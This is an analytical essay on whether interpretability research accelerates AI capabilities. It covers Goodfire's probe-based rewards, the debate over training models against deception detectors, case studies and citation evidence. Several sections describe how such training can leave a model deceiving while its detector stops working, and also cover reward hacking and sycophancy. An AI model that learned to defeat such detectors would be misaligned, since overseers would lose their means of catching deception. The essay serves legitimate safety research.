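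McGrath anticipates the worry that interpretability would help build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, by letting AI improve itself. He writes that he doesn't want this and Goodfire isn't pursuing it. The company wants to extract new knowledge from scientific models that already outperform people in one field, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold. These goals don't limit what others do with the methods Goodfire publishes.

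### Losing the test

A held-out test is a safety check that developers never use in training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed using interpretability as one. Developers would train a model without using interpretability, then look inside it for signs of deception. Finding none would be informative because training had not pushed the model towards that result.

If a company has already trained a model against the signs of deception that a detector looks for, and the detector then finds none, the model may have stopped deceiving people or the detector may have stopped working. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later named this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique".

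Publishing such a method can therefore have a second downside, besides any gain in capability, because other developers may adopt it and lose a safety tool. The earlier cases carried little risk of this. DuoAttention, for example, uses retrieval heads to save memory but does not change the model's parameters, so the heads are as easy to find as before.

One reply to Neel Nanda's post on the dispute explains why critics treat internals differently from behaviour. Developers who train against bad behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check its activations. If they also train against the activations, they have no deeper level left to check.

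McGrath takes the objection seriously and proposes separate tools for training and testing. Training requires tools that use little enough compute to run on every example, such as sparse autoencoders. A final audit happens once, so it can use slow and thorough tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internals. He concedes that the plan is hypothetical and needs extensive testing. He also notes that the tools' independence is limited, because the most successful ones so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If training undermines that assumption, several tools could become less effective at once.

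Satya Benson asked in *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) whether choosing among the parts of a gradient, as intentional design does, avoids the usual problem with training on interpretability. One reply was that this would work only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part, and that they can't. Another compared the plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. These replies are arguments from principle, unsupported by experiments.

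Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety through neuroscience, is more sympathetic. He agrees in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but he defends some versions of it. His example is compassion. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside a learned model of the world. Compassion generally lasts a lifetime, which suggests that rewards based on internal states can be stable. However, Byrnes thinks that finding the right design requires a theory quite different from Goodfire's research.

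### Commercial pressure and ease of adoption

Goodfire's size intensified the dispute. In February 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The LessWrong user themanxloiner, in *themanxloiner s shortform*, asked whether this was a big deal for the field. A critic replied that there was now a lab whose whole offering was measuring misalignment and training against that measurement. Critics also doubted that investors could recoup their money unless Goodfire helped the companies that build the most capable models.

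McGrath replied in the thread that he would endorse using such techniques in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. He also argued that frontier developers would be terrible customers because there are very few of them, they could build the method themselves, and Goodfire could hardly integrate it into their systems without giving away its secrets. The critic was partly reassured but thought one of these developers might buy Goodfire.

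When asked why Goodfire didn't rule out selling to leading AI companies altogether, McGrath said it might want to sell them monitoring tools, or techniques with a "small but bounded" effect on capability, such as reducing hallucinations. The commitment therefore depends on Goodfire's own judgment of what is safe enough to sell.

Goodfire's founders were similarly cautious in *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They advised against using the techniques to make a model less deceptive for now, and preferred problems like hallucinations, where the stakes are low and they can check results independently. They also hold back some research, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that they can retreat if a technique turns out to be dangerous. Dan Balsam, one of the founders, said that Goodfire sells monitoring, so a method that ruined monitoring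 would hurt its business. Since then, however, Goodfire has begun to market Silico, a "platform for intentional model design", so training with interpretability is now one of its products.

Whether frontier developers would adopt the method also depends on how hard it is to implement. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, at first called it "a massive pain" to add to their highly optimised training software, and expected developers to do so only for a major gain. A commenter disagreed, saying developers could run the probe on each response and add its score to the existing reward, and expected this to take "at most a few days to implement". The probe itself needs almost no memory or computation.

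Nanda agreed that this version would be "only fairly annoying", but he still thought companies would resist adding complexity to an expensive training run. He later noted that a common kind of reward model is more or less a probe on a language model's last layer. Companies have used such reward models in training before, which suggested to him that the method is feasible. He also found this reassuring, because nothing really bad had happened to interpretability as a result.

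The commenter's argument is more convincing, at least for the simple version of the method. A method that fits into existing software and costs a ninetieth as much as a language-model judge is worth trying even without a very large benefit. Its simplicity also limits Goodfire's counterfactual effect, since other teams could easily have combined a probe with reinforcement learning. McGrath mentions that the research group FAR AI published a more detailed study of similar methods within days of *Features as Rewards*.

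### Nanda's case for the research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), Nanda argues that the critics are treating an open question as settled. He doesn't know whether these methods would be good for safety in frontier training, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He notes that he, FAR AI and researchers on an Anthropic fellowship have all worked in the area.

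He argues that some goals are easier to specify in terms of a model's internal features than its behaviour. For example, a developer might want a model to behave well for the right reasons, and not just because it has noticed a test, but the behaviour can look identical in both cases. He also says critics apply an inconsistent standard, because all training pushes a model to score well on some imperfect measure of what developers want, and nobody objects when that measure is the model's behaviour.

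Nanda also sees interpretability as a set of tools that training would not necessarily break all at once. If training makes one kind of probe unreliable, another kind, or a probe for a different concept, may still work. He questions how much there is to lose, because he trusts no existing lie detector and companies' use of interpretability in audits is still experimental. This is a fair point about the present but a weaker reason to relax, because the plan that critics want to protect depends on what these tools may become.

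His critics' best reply is that companies will probably adopt any technique that helps unless someone has already shown that it damages the detectors. A company with a method that seems to cure some bad behaviour would have little reason to wait while it built an independent check. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily test for such damage and that he would probably assign someone to do so himself. But he accepted that, besides showing damage, researchers might also have to show that the damaged tool had been useful or that the training method hadn't really worked.

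Nanda guesses that training on a model's internals purely to improve capability, for instance to write tidier code, would do much less harm to audits than using them to make a model seem safe. Code style has little to do with the signs of deception that an auditor looks for. If he is right, the applications that best fit the term "capability externality" are the least likely to make a safety tool unreliable, and well-meant safety training is more likely to do so.

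### What happened next

Goodfire's feature rewards were applied to capabilities within months. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the approach to produce training tasks for other models. They write that their method "builds on" feature rewards, and Connor Watts of Goodfire worked on both projects. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can solve only some of the time, because the model learns little from tasks that are trivial or impossible. One model can write such tasks for another, called the solver, but checking their difficulty requires the solver to attempt each one several times. A single attempt at a software-engineering task can take tens of minutes.

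Wolf and colleagues ran those attempts once, on an initial collection of tasks, and trained a probe on a frozen copy of the task-writing model to predict the results. The probe then supplied the reward for training the task-writing model to produce tasks that the solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts (or one or two of three for software engineering).

| Type of task | Solver | Share at the right difficulty, before | After |
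|---|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Finding and fixing bugs | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The method needed less than half as many solver attempts as checking each task directly, but it also led the model to write tasks about the same topic repeatedly. Taking the lowest score from several probes reduced this repetition and kept most of the benefit. The main results measure the tasks, so they don't establish how much stronger a solver becomes after training on them. Still, this is the clearest example of the motivation route, because the credit is explicit, the gain was measured, and the method was applied to maths and programming, where AI companies compete hardest.

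*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a related use of internal features. In reinforcement learning, a response should count as good only if it earns more reward than the model usually gets on that prompt, so training needs an estimate of the usual reward. The method estimates this with a simple probe on the model's own activations, which takes little enough compute to update at every training step. The probe makes training more efficient and doesn't target any particular behaviour.

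Goodfire has extended its own approach in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes between what a model expresses and what it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender but shouldn't base its decision on it. Penalising unwanted reliance during training reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. This required no change to the training data and did not harm general ability. In other experiments, the researchers used rewards from internal features to suppress reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task instead of doing it.

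The same study is the most direct evidence so far on the second drawback. After training, a newly fitted probe could still detect the targeted concept in most settings, and the original probe often remained reliable too. But some training methods made the original probe much worse, even when the unwanted behaviour had gone. Fel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's behaviour successfully doesn't show that the detector still works. This supports Nanda's view that the damage depends on the method and that researchers can measure it. It also makes the critics' worry about adoption more concrete, because a company that looked only at its model's improved behaviour could lose a detector without noticing. A company with an interest in the answer ran the experiments, and the largest model it tested had 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth the size of Kimi K3.

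## What the cases show about the size of the effect

The task-writing method is the latest of eleven reasonably well-documented cases. For each case, the table gives answers to the four questions about credit, measured gain, staying power and other paths.

| Case | Does the later team credit the finding? | Gain against a baseline | Scale or release | Another path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Yes, for the layer and its tests | Perplexity 21.0, against 24.0 for an earlier state space model; a lead of 0.2 as a hybrid | Later designs replaced the layer, but Mamba adapts it and Nvidia uses Mamba | Older recall tests; RWKV |
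| Hyena | Yes, for its tests | About 18% less computation than an older transformer design | Behind a newer transformer of similar size | Probably, as for H3 |
| StreamingLLM | The same team found the sinks | Up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the cache | In software from Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia | Probably, within months |
| OpenAI's softmax term | Cites two similar ideas | None published | In gpt-oss | Miller's formula came first |
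| Gated attention | Uses sinks to explain the gate, not as its origin | Perplexity 5.76, against 6.03 | In several generations of Qwen and in Kimi K3 | Yes, trial and error |
| DuoAttention | Yes, for the idea of retrieval heads | Memory smaller by a factor of 1.67 to 2.55 | No confirmed commercial use | Probably, from a pruning method |
| Hybrids that keep retrieval heads | The same researchers made the finding | 2% of heads kept, where earlier hybrids needed 25% | Up to 1.5 billion parameters | Unclear |
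| Training against disabled retrieval heads | Yes | Long-text score up from 46.4 to 48.7 (47.2 with other heads) | 8 billion parameters | Partly |
| CoCoMix | Yes | 21.5% fewer tokens, but more computation | Up to 1.38 billion parameters | Yes, learned codebooks |
| Feature rewards | The same team built the probes | 58% fewer hallucinations, or 10% with the probes off | 12 billion parameters | Yes, FAR AI had similar methods |
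| Task writing | Yes | Share of bug-fixing tasks at the right difficulty up from 9.8% to 19.6% | Effect on the solver not established | Checking every task, with over twice the attempts |

### What kind of gain, and for whom

Most of these gains are savings. StreamingLLM, DuoAttention and the hybrids reduce memory or time, CoCoMix reduces the amount of training text, and feature rewards reduce the cost of grading. The gated model's lead on texts of 128,000 tokens and the fall in hallucinations come closest to new abilities. A developer could probably have achieved much of the first by spending more on longer training texts, and much of the second by spending more on a grader with web search. Savings still matter for capability, because a company can spend what it saves on a larger model or a longer training run.

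In six of the eleven cases, the method can't work without the finding or the tool: StreamingLLM, the hybrids, the training against disabled heads, CoCoMix, feature rewards and task writing. The credit is therefore easy to establish, but we can infer little from this about the size of the effect. Of the six, only StreamingLLM is known to be in wide use. With H3, Hyena and DuoAttention, the designers learned from the finding what to look for and then built something of their own. Such influence is harder to prove, but it has spread at least as far, since Mamba builds on H3's block.

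Few of these gains were accidental, as a capability externality is supposed to be. The researchers who identified retrieval heads and developed StreamingLLM and feature rewards all saw a practical use for their own work. The clearest accidents are H3, Hyena and CoCoMix, whose designers used findings or tools that other people had developed to understand models. These are also among the weakest cases in the table. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that the biggest gains come from findings made with no use in mind.

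### Chan's objection

Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that H3 should not change anyone's opinion much. Other teams had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. The discussion produced a short list of additions to neural networks that had survived: attention itself, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), layer normalisation (which rescales activations) and better ways of representing each token's position.

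Three years later, Chan's claim needs some qualification. Gated attention has remained in use at commercial scale, but it came from trial and error. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what OpenAI's softmax term adds, and Nvidia's Mamba layers have only an indirect link to induction heads. StreamingLLM is the case most clearly based on a finding and most clearly adopted, but it doesn't change the model's own capabilities. If Chan's claim is that no interpretability finding has clearly caused a lasting improvement in a leading model, it still holds, though less securely than in 2023.

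His explanation covers only some of the cases. The Bitter Lesson concerns structure that designers build into a network, and neither a cache policy nor a reward from a probe is structure of that kind. More computing power doesn't make these methods pointless, but a change of architecture might. When three out of four layers keep a fixed-size state, there is much less cache to shrink, and gated attention leaves less of an attention sink to preserve.

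Chan also pointed out that because so few advances of any kind last, each case carries little information, and a single one that did last could matter a great deal. Suppose that 99 findings in 100 change nothing and the last brings a major advance forward by a year. The average speedup is less than four days per finding, but someone who had seen only the first 99 would have estimated zero. Eleven cases with mostly small effects therefore don't rule out a twelfth with a large one.

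More broadly, a commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". Another participant asked how he could be sure he would know about one, which is a fair question because companies publish little about training. The first commenter expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, and was unsure only whether it would help more than working on capabilities directly.

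### Potts's reply, and what counts as interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) considers it unfair to charge the field with having produced no improvements, and says one could make "a very long list" of counterexamples. Potts works on interpretability at Stanford and wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

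The oldest example Potts gives is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. If Potts is right, Chan's claim about state-of-the-art models was already too strong when he made it, although other designs soon overtook the classifier. Potts also lists H3 and Based, which he traces to induction heads, and the register tokens that improved vision transformers.

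His remaining example is weaker. He says that causal abstraction, a method that matches parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm, has improved the steering of language models. But on AxBench, a benchmark he helped create, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering. An improvement over earlier steering methods is of little use to a developer who gets better results by rewording the prompt.

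Potts then makes a much larger claim, that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He writes that such analysis is still interpretability, even if it is "free-form, ad hoc" and relies on intuition. One of his examples is the long study of attention's outlier values and sinks. Another is the work on position encodings, in which researchers studied how transformers represented position, saw the limits of the early scheme and replaced it with ones that helped make very long contexts possible.

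Better position encodings are also among the surviving improvements listed in the discussion of Chan's argument. Nobody there disputes that the improvement was real and lasted as models grew. The two sides disagree about whether to credit it to interpretability, and the count of the eleven cases depends on the same question. A narrow definition of interpretability might require a structured method, such as removing heads, training a probe or fitting a sparse autoencoder. A broad one would also include the informal study of attention patterns.

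| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8 | 11 |
| Known to be in a large developer's models or software | 1 (H3, through Mamba) | 4 |
| Of these, the finding clearly helped to prompt the method | 1, indirectly | 2, one of them indirectly |

The broad definition adds StreamingLLM, the softmax term and gated attention, the three cases that companies have adopted most directly. If the study of attention patterns is left out, the field therefore appears to have many laboratory results and almost no products, even though models from OpenAI and Alibaba use findings from that work. The boundary between the two definitions isn't sharp. In the StreamingLLM case, Xiao and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping the first tokens for line breaks, which is more than informal inspection. Moving that case to the narrow column would change that column's figures to 9, 2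 and 2.

The broad definition counts any look at a network's internals as interpretability. Almost every improvement in design then involves interpretability, so the claim that interpretability leads to improvements is true nearly by definition. That makes the claim of little use for judging whether an interpretability team's paper sped anything up. Engineers would look at attention scores to fix faults even if no research field were devoted to explaining them. The narrow definition is more useful here because it covers work that might not have happened without the field. Potts himself advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models, which suggests that he isn't satisfied with the very long list either.

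### Evidence from citations

Single cases can't show how much a whole field affects its neighbours. Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure this for natural language processing, using citation data and their survey of 138 people. They started with every paper from the two main conferences between 2018 and 2023, including 477 on interpretability and analysis. They then used Semantic Scholar to add the works that these papers cited and the later ones that cited them. Most of the added papers had no subject label, so the team trained a classifier to guess one from the title and abstract. Its accuracy was 78.1% and 87.8% on two extra sets of labelled papers.

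Interpretability papers are well cited by most measures. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year, and only papers on ethics and on large language models did better in this comparison. Most of the citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field, and papers on efficient methods and on large language models, two subjects close to capabilities, were among those that cited it most often. The field also ranked second in betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others.

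Semantic Scholar sorts citations by whether the later paper uses the earlier one as background, borrows its method or compares results. Researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, but cited the leading papers from other fields mainly for their methods. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual, and that in most citations researchers don't credit it with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

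Interpretability research could still affect capabilities by changing how researchers think about models. Among survey respondents who didn't work in the field, 60% had taken research ideas from it and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. Only 9 of the 138 said it didn't affect their work. Similarly, a participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, had shaped how a great many people understand deep learning. He compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely improves research even though nobody can point to the result. The sceptical commenter replied that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere. Neither had a measurement, and the survey doesn't settle the question, because researchers who understand models better won't necessarily build better ones.

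Citations also can't show what a team would have done without the cited work, and some don't claim any influence, as when OpenAI described two ideas as "similar" to its softmax term. They leave out everything that companies don't publish. The starting set used by Mosbach and colleagues excluded machine-learning conferences, company blogs and forums, where much mechanistic work appears, and their data ended just as that work began to grow quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025.

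No newer study seems to repeat the combination of citation graph and survey. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) uses citations to compare technical topics, and ranks interpretability below deep learning but above gradient boosting, a standard way of making predictions from tables of data. Businesses rely on gradient boosting every day, so the ranking is evidence of what researchers write about but very little evidence of what developers use.

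### The surveys of 2026

More recent reviews look directly for practical uses. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects over 200 papers on mechanistic interpretability and groups their applications under alignment, capability and efficiency. A typical method in the capability group finds the attention heads and other components that matter most for arithmetic and trains only those, keeping most of the model frozen. Another finds the few neurons that handle a particular language and trains them on a small amount of text.

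The collection shows that many teams are now trying to use interpretability findings to improve models, which was less obvious in 2023. It doesn't show how often they beat ordinary methods. Zhang and colleagues also define these uses broadly. They include a way of merging models that first discards the smallest changes to their parameters, and they class this step as a kind of analysis, though an engineer could do it without explaining anything about how the models work. They argue that scaling is running into bottlenecks and that further progress has to come from understanding models' internals, but a catalogue of published applications can't test that.

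A less optimistic review covers explanation methods of all kinds. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing a new method and 76% as demonstrating or discussing a concrete effect on some later task. The second figure sounds high, but a paragraph of speculation at the end of a paper is enough to qualify. (The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.)

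Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations rarely influence real work, but their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gave more favourable results. Of these respondents, 52.9% had wanted to debug a model, 44.1% said that explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately. This is thin evidence that interpretability tools speed up engineering, because people who found the methods useful were more likely to answer. Most respondents also used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input affected the output and is older than the techniques behind most of the eleven cases.

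Orgad and colleagues, who want the field to be more useful, report reviewers' complaints from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer said the work wasn't actionable enough, even though the researchers had chosen to submit to a workshop on that subject. Orgad and colleagues also accept that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and a developer who only wants a better model would ask for that evidence.

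### Studying only the findings that people used

The table of cases includes only findings that somebody used or linked to a new design. It omits the many findings that led to nothing, which makes the field look more dangerous than it is, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a typical paper is to help capability. Mosbach's starting set alone had 477 papers, and most of the eleven cases rest on work from outside it. If the table held every use, the average paper's effect on capability would be close to zero. But it certainly misses some uses because they stay secret, and this makes the field look safer than it is.

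The citation evidence has a similar problem. Mosbach and colleagues found that more than a third of 456 papers proposed new methods, but those papers had been selected because they drew heavily on the field's ten most-cited works. The share therefore doesn't estimate the odds that an ordinary finding leads to a method.

A better design would take a random sample of interpretability papers from one year, follow each for several years, and do the same for a sample from another subfield. The comparison matters because research on data or optimisers also speeds up capabilities, and a scientist who left interpretability might well move to those areas. One could also start with the changes that current models share and find out why their designers made them. This would help to avoid mistakes like crediting gated attention to the discovery of attention sinks. No one appears to have done either kind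 of study on a large scale.

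## Whether interpretability helps capability more than safety

The findings that improve capabilities may also make AI safer, so even a full count of the capability gains wouldn't show whether interpretability does more harm than good. Several people have tried to weigh the two effects, most of them before the newest cases appeared. Some expect a better understanding of models to favour safer designs. Others expect companies to use most useful findings to build stronger models, because that is easier than making models safe. Dario Amodei and some policy writers count many of the practical uses as benefits in themselves.

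### Olah's bet on deliberate design

Evan Hubinger set out an early version of the optimistic view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. The account is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah commented on it that it was a pretty accurate description of what he thought.

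Olah cared most about auditing, in which researchers would inspect what a model has learned before a company releases it. If they found something dangerous, the company could discard the model and train another. His team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly changes an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out the change from the network's internals alone, without seeing its mistakes.

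Olah also hoped for what he called deliberate design. Developers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise test scores. With better tools, they could choose a change because they understood why the model works, and would know more about how it might fail. He compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who know only this method may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when that analysis is missing.

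Deliberate design would produce better models as well as safer ones, and Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities. He thought the result depended on whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs. If it can, capabilities advance faster, but the field also adopts a method that makes models easier to align with human goals. Olah expected that benefit to outweigh the harm from faster progress. If it can't, interpretability does little for capabilities and remains useful for audits.

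In the comments, he said deliberate design was so far behind trial and error that he expected interpretability to be useful in other ways well before it sped up capabilities. If it had already seemed to be speeding them up, he would have been "a bit more cautious" about this kind of argument. The best example of a capability success he could think of was a study of the checkerboard patterns that some networks leave in the images they generate. He found it striking that the study was less about raising a benchmark score than about getting models to do what their designers intended.

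The eleven cases don't fit either of Olah's outcomes. The finding about induction heads helped H3's designers, yet the field didn't switch to deliberate design. A finding can evidently speed up ordinary trial and error by showing designers where to look.

One reader of Hubinger's post foresaw this. He imagined some researchers explaining today's models, and others, who mostly experiment, using those explanations to narrow their search and build a stronger model that nobody understands. Capabilities would then advance faster without the change in working methods that was supposed to make up for it. The better defence of Olah's bet is that the acceleration has been small so far.

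Another reader worried that some understanding could be more dangerous than none, because it might be enough to build a very capable system but not a safe one. The reply was that developers probably don't need that understanding to build a very capable system. Evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, and methods that work without insight into the model were already powerful in 2019. If developers will build such a system anyway, a method they understand better at least adds a safer option, and if it is also the quickest method, even a developer who ignores safety will use it. This is a good argument for understanding that is part of how a system is designed. It is a weaker argument for a finding like the one about induction heads, which designers can use while knowing almost nothing else about the resulting model.

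### Hobbhahn's defender's advantage

*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) applies a test from biosecurity to AI. Biosecurity researchers ask whether a piece of work would help someone trying to stop a pandemic more than someone trying to start one. Making a virus more dangerous in order to design a vaccine does badly on this test, because the virus then certainly exists and the vaccine may not work. Better ventilation does well because it protects against many diseases and doesn't help an attacker.

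Hobbhahn thought that most interpretability research was more like ventilation. A tool that shows what a model is doing helps safety immediately, because a developer can respond to a warning by switching the model off, but it helps capabilities only once somebody invents an improvement. Researchers can develop the tool on existing models, whereas some virus research requires creating a more dangerous virus first. They can also use it during training, before deployment. Lessons from one kind of network often carry over to another.

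Hobbhahn's other main reason was that safety needs interpretability more than capability does. A developer who wants a higher test score can try a change and check the score. No such score can rule out deception, and he didn't see how anyone could do that in the long run without understanding the system in great detail.

This last point has held up well, since most of the capability gains could have been reached another way, often by plain experiment. Turning a finding into a capability does take further work, but this offers little protection because the work can be quick. Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks and presented StreamingLLM in the same paper, and other researchers used retrieval heads to shrink caches about three months after Wu and colleagues identified them.

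Hobbhahn thought that general interpretability methods give the defender a clearer advantage than understanding one specific phenomenon very well, which might give almost none. The cases partly support this. Eight of the eleven come from work on three specific phenomena (induction heads, attention sinks and retrieval heads). Sparse autoencoders, a general tool, led only to CoCoMix, whose effect was slight. But probes are also a general tool, and they made both feature rewards and the task-writing method possible.

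Hobbhahn worried that someone might use Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking to make models learn faster. Grokking is when a network that has memorised its training examples later starts, rather suddenly, to get new examples right. Hobbhahn still thought Nanda had been right to publish. Nanda replied that he worried least about this kind of work, since it concerned toy models far from the most capable ones. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because induction heads were also found in very small transformers, and the H3 architecture followed within about a year.

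### The argument from staffing, and a reply

A commenter in LessWrong's 2023 discussion of H3 reached the opposite conclusion and called the field "net-bad". The commenter argued that people can use an advance in interpretability for either safety or capability, but safety is the harder problem and fewer people work on it. A finding equally relevant to both will therefore do more for capability, because more people are ready to use it there and they have less left to work out.

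The commenter also said that several capability papers had drawn on Anthropic's research on transformers, but knew of only one new safety method that had come from interpretability. That method, activation addition, steers a model by adding a chosen list of numbers to its activations. Others in the discussion suggested only two more: a similar steering method that a second team had developed independently, and a technique for editing the facts a model has stored.

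According to the commenter, the two lists differ because of how the research began. Anthropic had explored transformers in general, whereas the activation addition team had set out to understand what a model values. In this view, broad exploration finds the easy gains first, and most of those are in capability. The commenter therefore wanted researchers to study models' values, or other properties that matter mainly for safety, and expected solving superposition to do more harm than good. Superposition occurs when a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

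Sparse autoencoders, the best-known attempt to untangle superposition, have since become a test of that prediction. They have contributed little to capability so far, and critics dispute how much they have contributed to safety. Because they only partly solve superposition, the prediction could still come true.

One participant challenged the inference that an easier problem gains more from interpretability. A problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little. If a problem is hard because nobody has found a workable approach, finding one could be extremely valuable. The participant took no position on the overall balance, and allowed that safety might be so hard that most interpretability doesn't help with it either.

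The same reasoning applies to staffing. Having many capability researchers makes it more likely that one of them will use a published finding, but also that another would soon have made the same discovery anyway. The commenter's premises are plausible, but they imply effects in opposite directions, so they can't settle the question without some estimate of how large each effect is.

### An illustration with invented numbers

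A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a team publishes one finding. Its counterfactual effect is

expected months gained = chance that someone uses it × months gained if they do × chance that nobody else would soon have found it

The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Effect | Chance of use | Months if used | Chance that nobody else soon finds it | Expected months |
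|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Capability, with less competition | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Rare capability insight | 0.01 | 24 | 1 | 0.24 |

The top row uses the commenter's premises that capability researchers are more likely to use the finding and gain twice as much from it when they do. But capability research has many people, so the chance that nobody else there would soon have found it is only 0.2, compared with 0.7 in safety research, which has fewer. Safety therefore gains 0.02 months more than capabilities, or about 14 hours.

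If the chance of a capability gain rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected capability gain becomes 0.18 and the conclusion reverses. The expected safety and capability gains are equal when that chance is about 0.23. Nobody can estimate a chance that precisely, and even for induction heads the evidence supports only a rough guess. For an ordinary finding, a reasonable estimate is therefore that both effects are small and either could be larger.

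In the bottom row, which matters more, the finding has a 1% chance of containing an insight that nobody else would have had and that brings capabilities forward by two years. This adds 0.24 months to the ordinary 0.12, tripling the expected capability gain. Even if the chance that nobody else would have found the insight is only 0.2, the total is 0.168 months, which is still more than the safety gain.

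The online post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* makes a distinction that fits these two kinds of gain. Some improvements, such as better settings or a slight change to an existing architecture, stay within the current way of building AI. Others open a new one, as the discovery of scaling laws did by letting developers predict how much better a larger model would be. Nearly all of the eleven cases are improvements within the current approach.

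In a more extreme case, a model that could explain its own neurons and write software well might use what it learned to improve itself rapidly. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* points out that GPT-4 has already explained individual neurons in the much older GPT-2. However, a model could also improve itself through ordinary automated experiments, so interpretability's contribution would again depend on how much sooner it made self-improvement possible.

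A rare insight might help safety instead. Adding 0.24 months to both sides gives 0.36 for capability and 0.38 for safety, so the margin is still 0.02. Rare insights are a reason to think the field is harmful only if they are more likely, or larger, on the capability side. The commenter on H3 would probably say they are, while Olah would expect the opposite.

The calculation also gives equal weight to a month of capability progress and a month of safety progress. If a month of faster capabilities does twice as much harm as a month of safety research does good, the ordinary capability figure counts as 0.24 and easily outweighs the safety gain. That ratio depends on how dangerous AI is and how much good it does in the meantime.

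### Useful applications as a benefit

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* treats some of the practical uses as reasons to do the research. Companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its mistakes. Mortgage lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody can explain. AI can also predict patterns in DNA and proteins, but biologists struggle to learn anything from those predictions. Better interpretability could help with all three problems.

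Amodei said openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that pay for explanations, and he invited competitors who disliked this to invest in the research too. He thinks that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but that people can influence the order in which things happen. He sees a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing very advanced AI within five to ten years, and feared that models as capable as a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Someone with these beliefs would accept a slight acceleration of capabilities to get reliable diagnosis sooner.

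*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists and written by one of its policy fellows, makes a similar case to the US government. It starts from a national commission's warning that officials won't use AI they find unpredictable and Congress won't pay for it. The memo recommends federal funding, research agreements to look for security weaknesses, and a preference for interpretable systems when agencies buy AI.

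It also describes three technical improvements that interpretability might let developers make: replacing outdated facts in a model, deleting secrets it has memorised, and blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. According to the memo, current methods for the first two tend to damage the model's performance, so these improvements have not yet been achieved.

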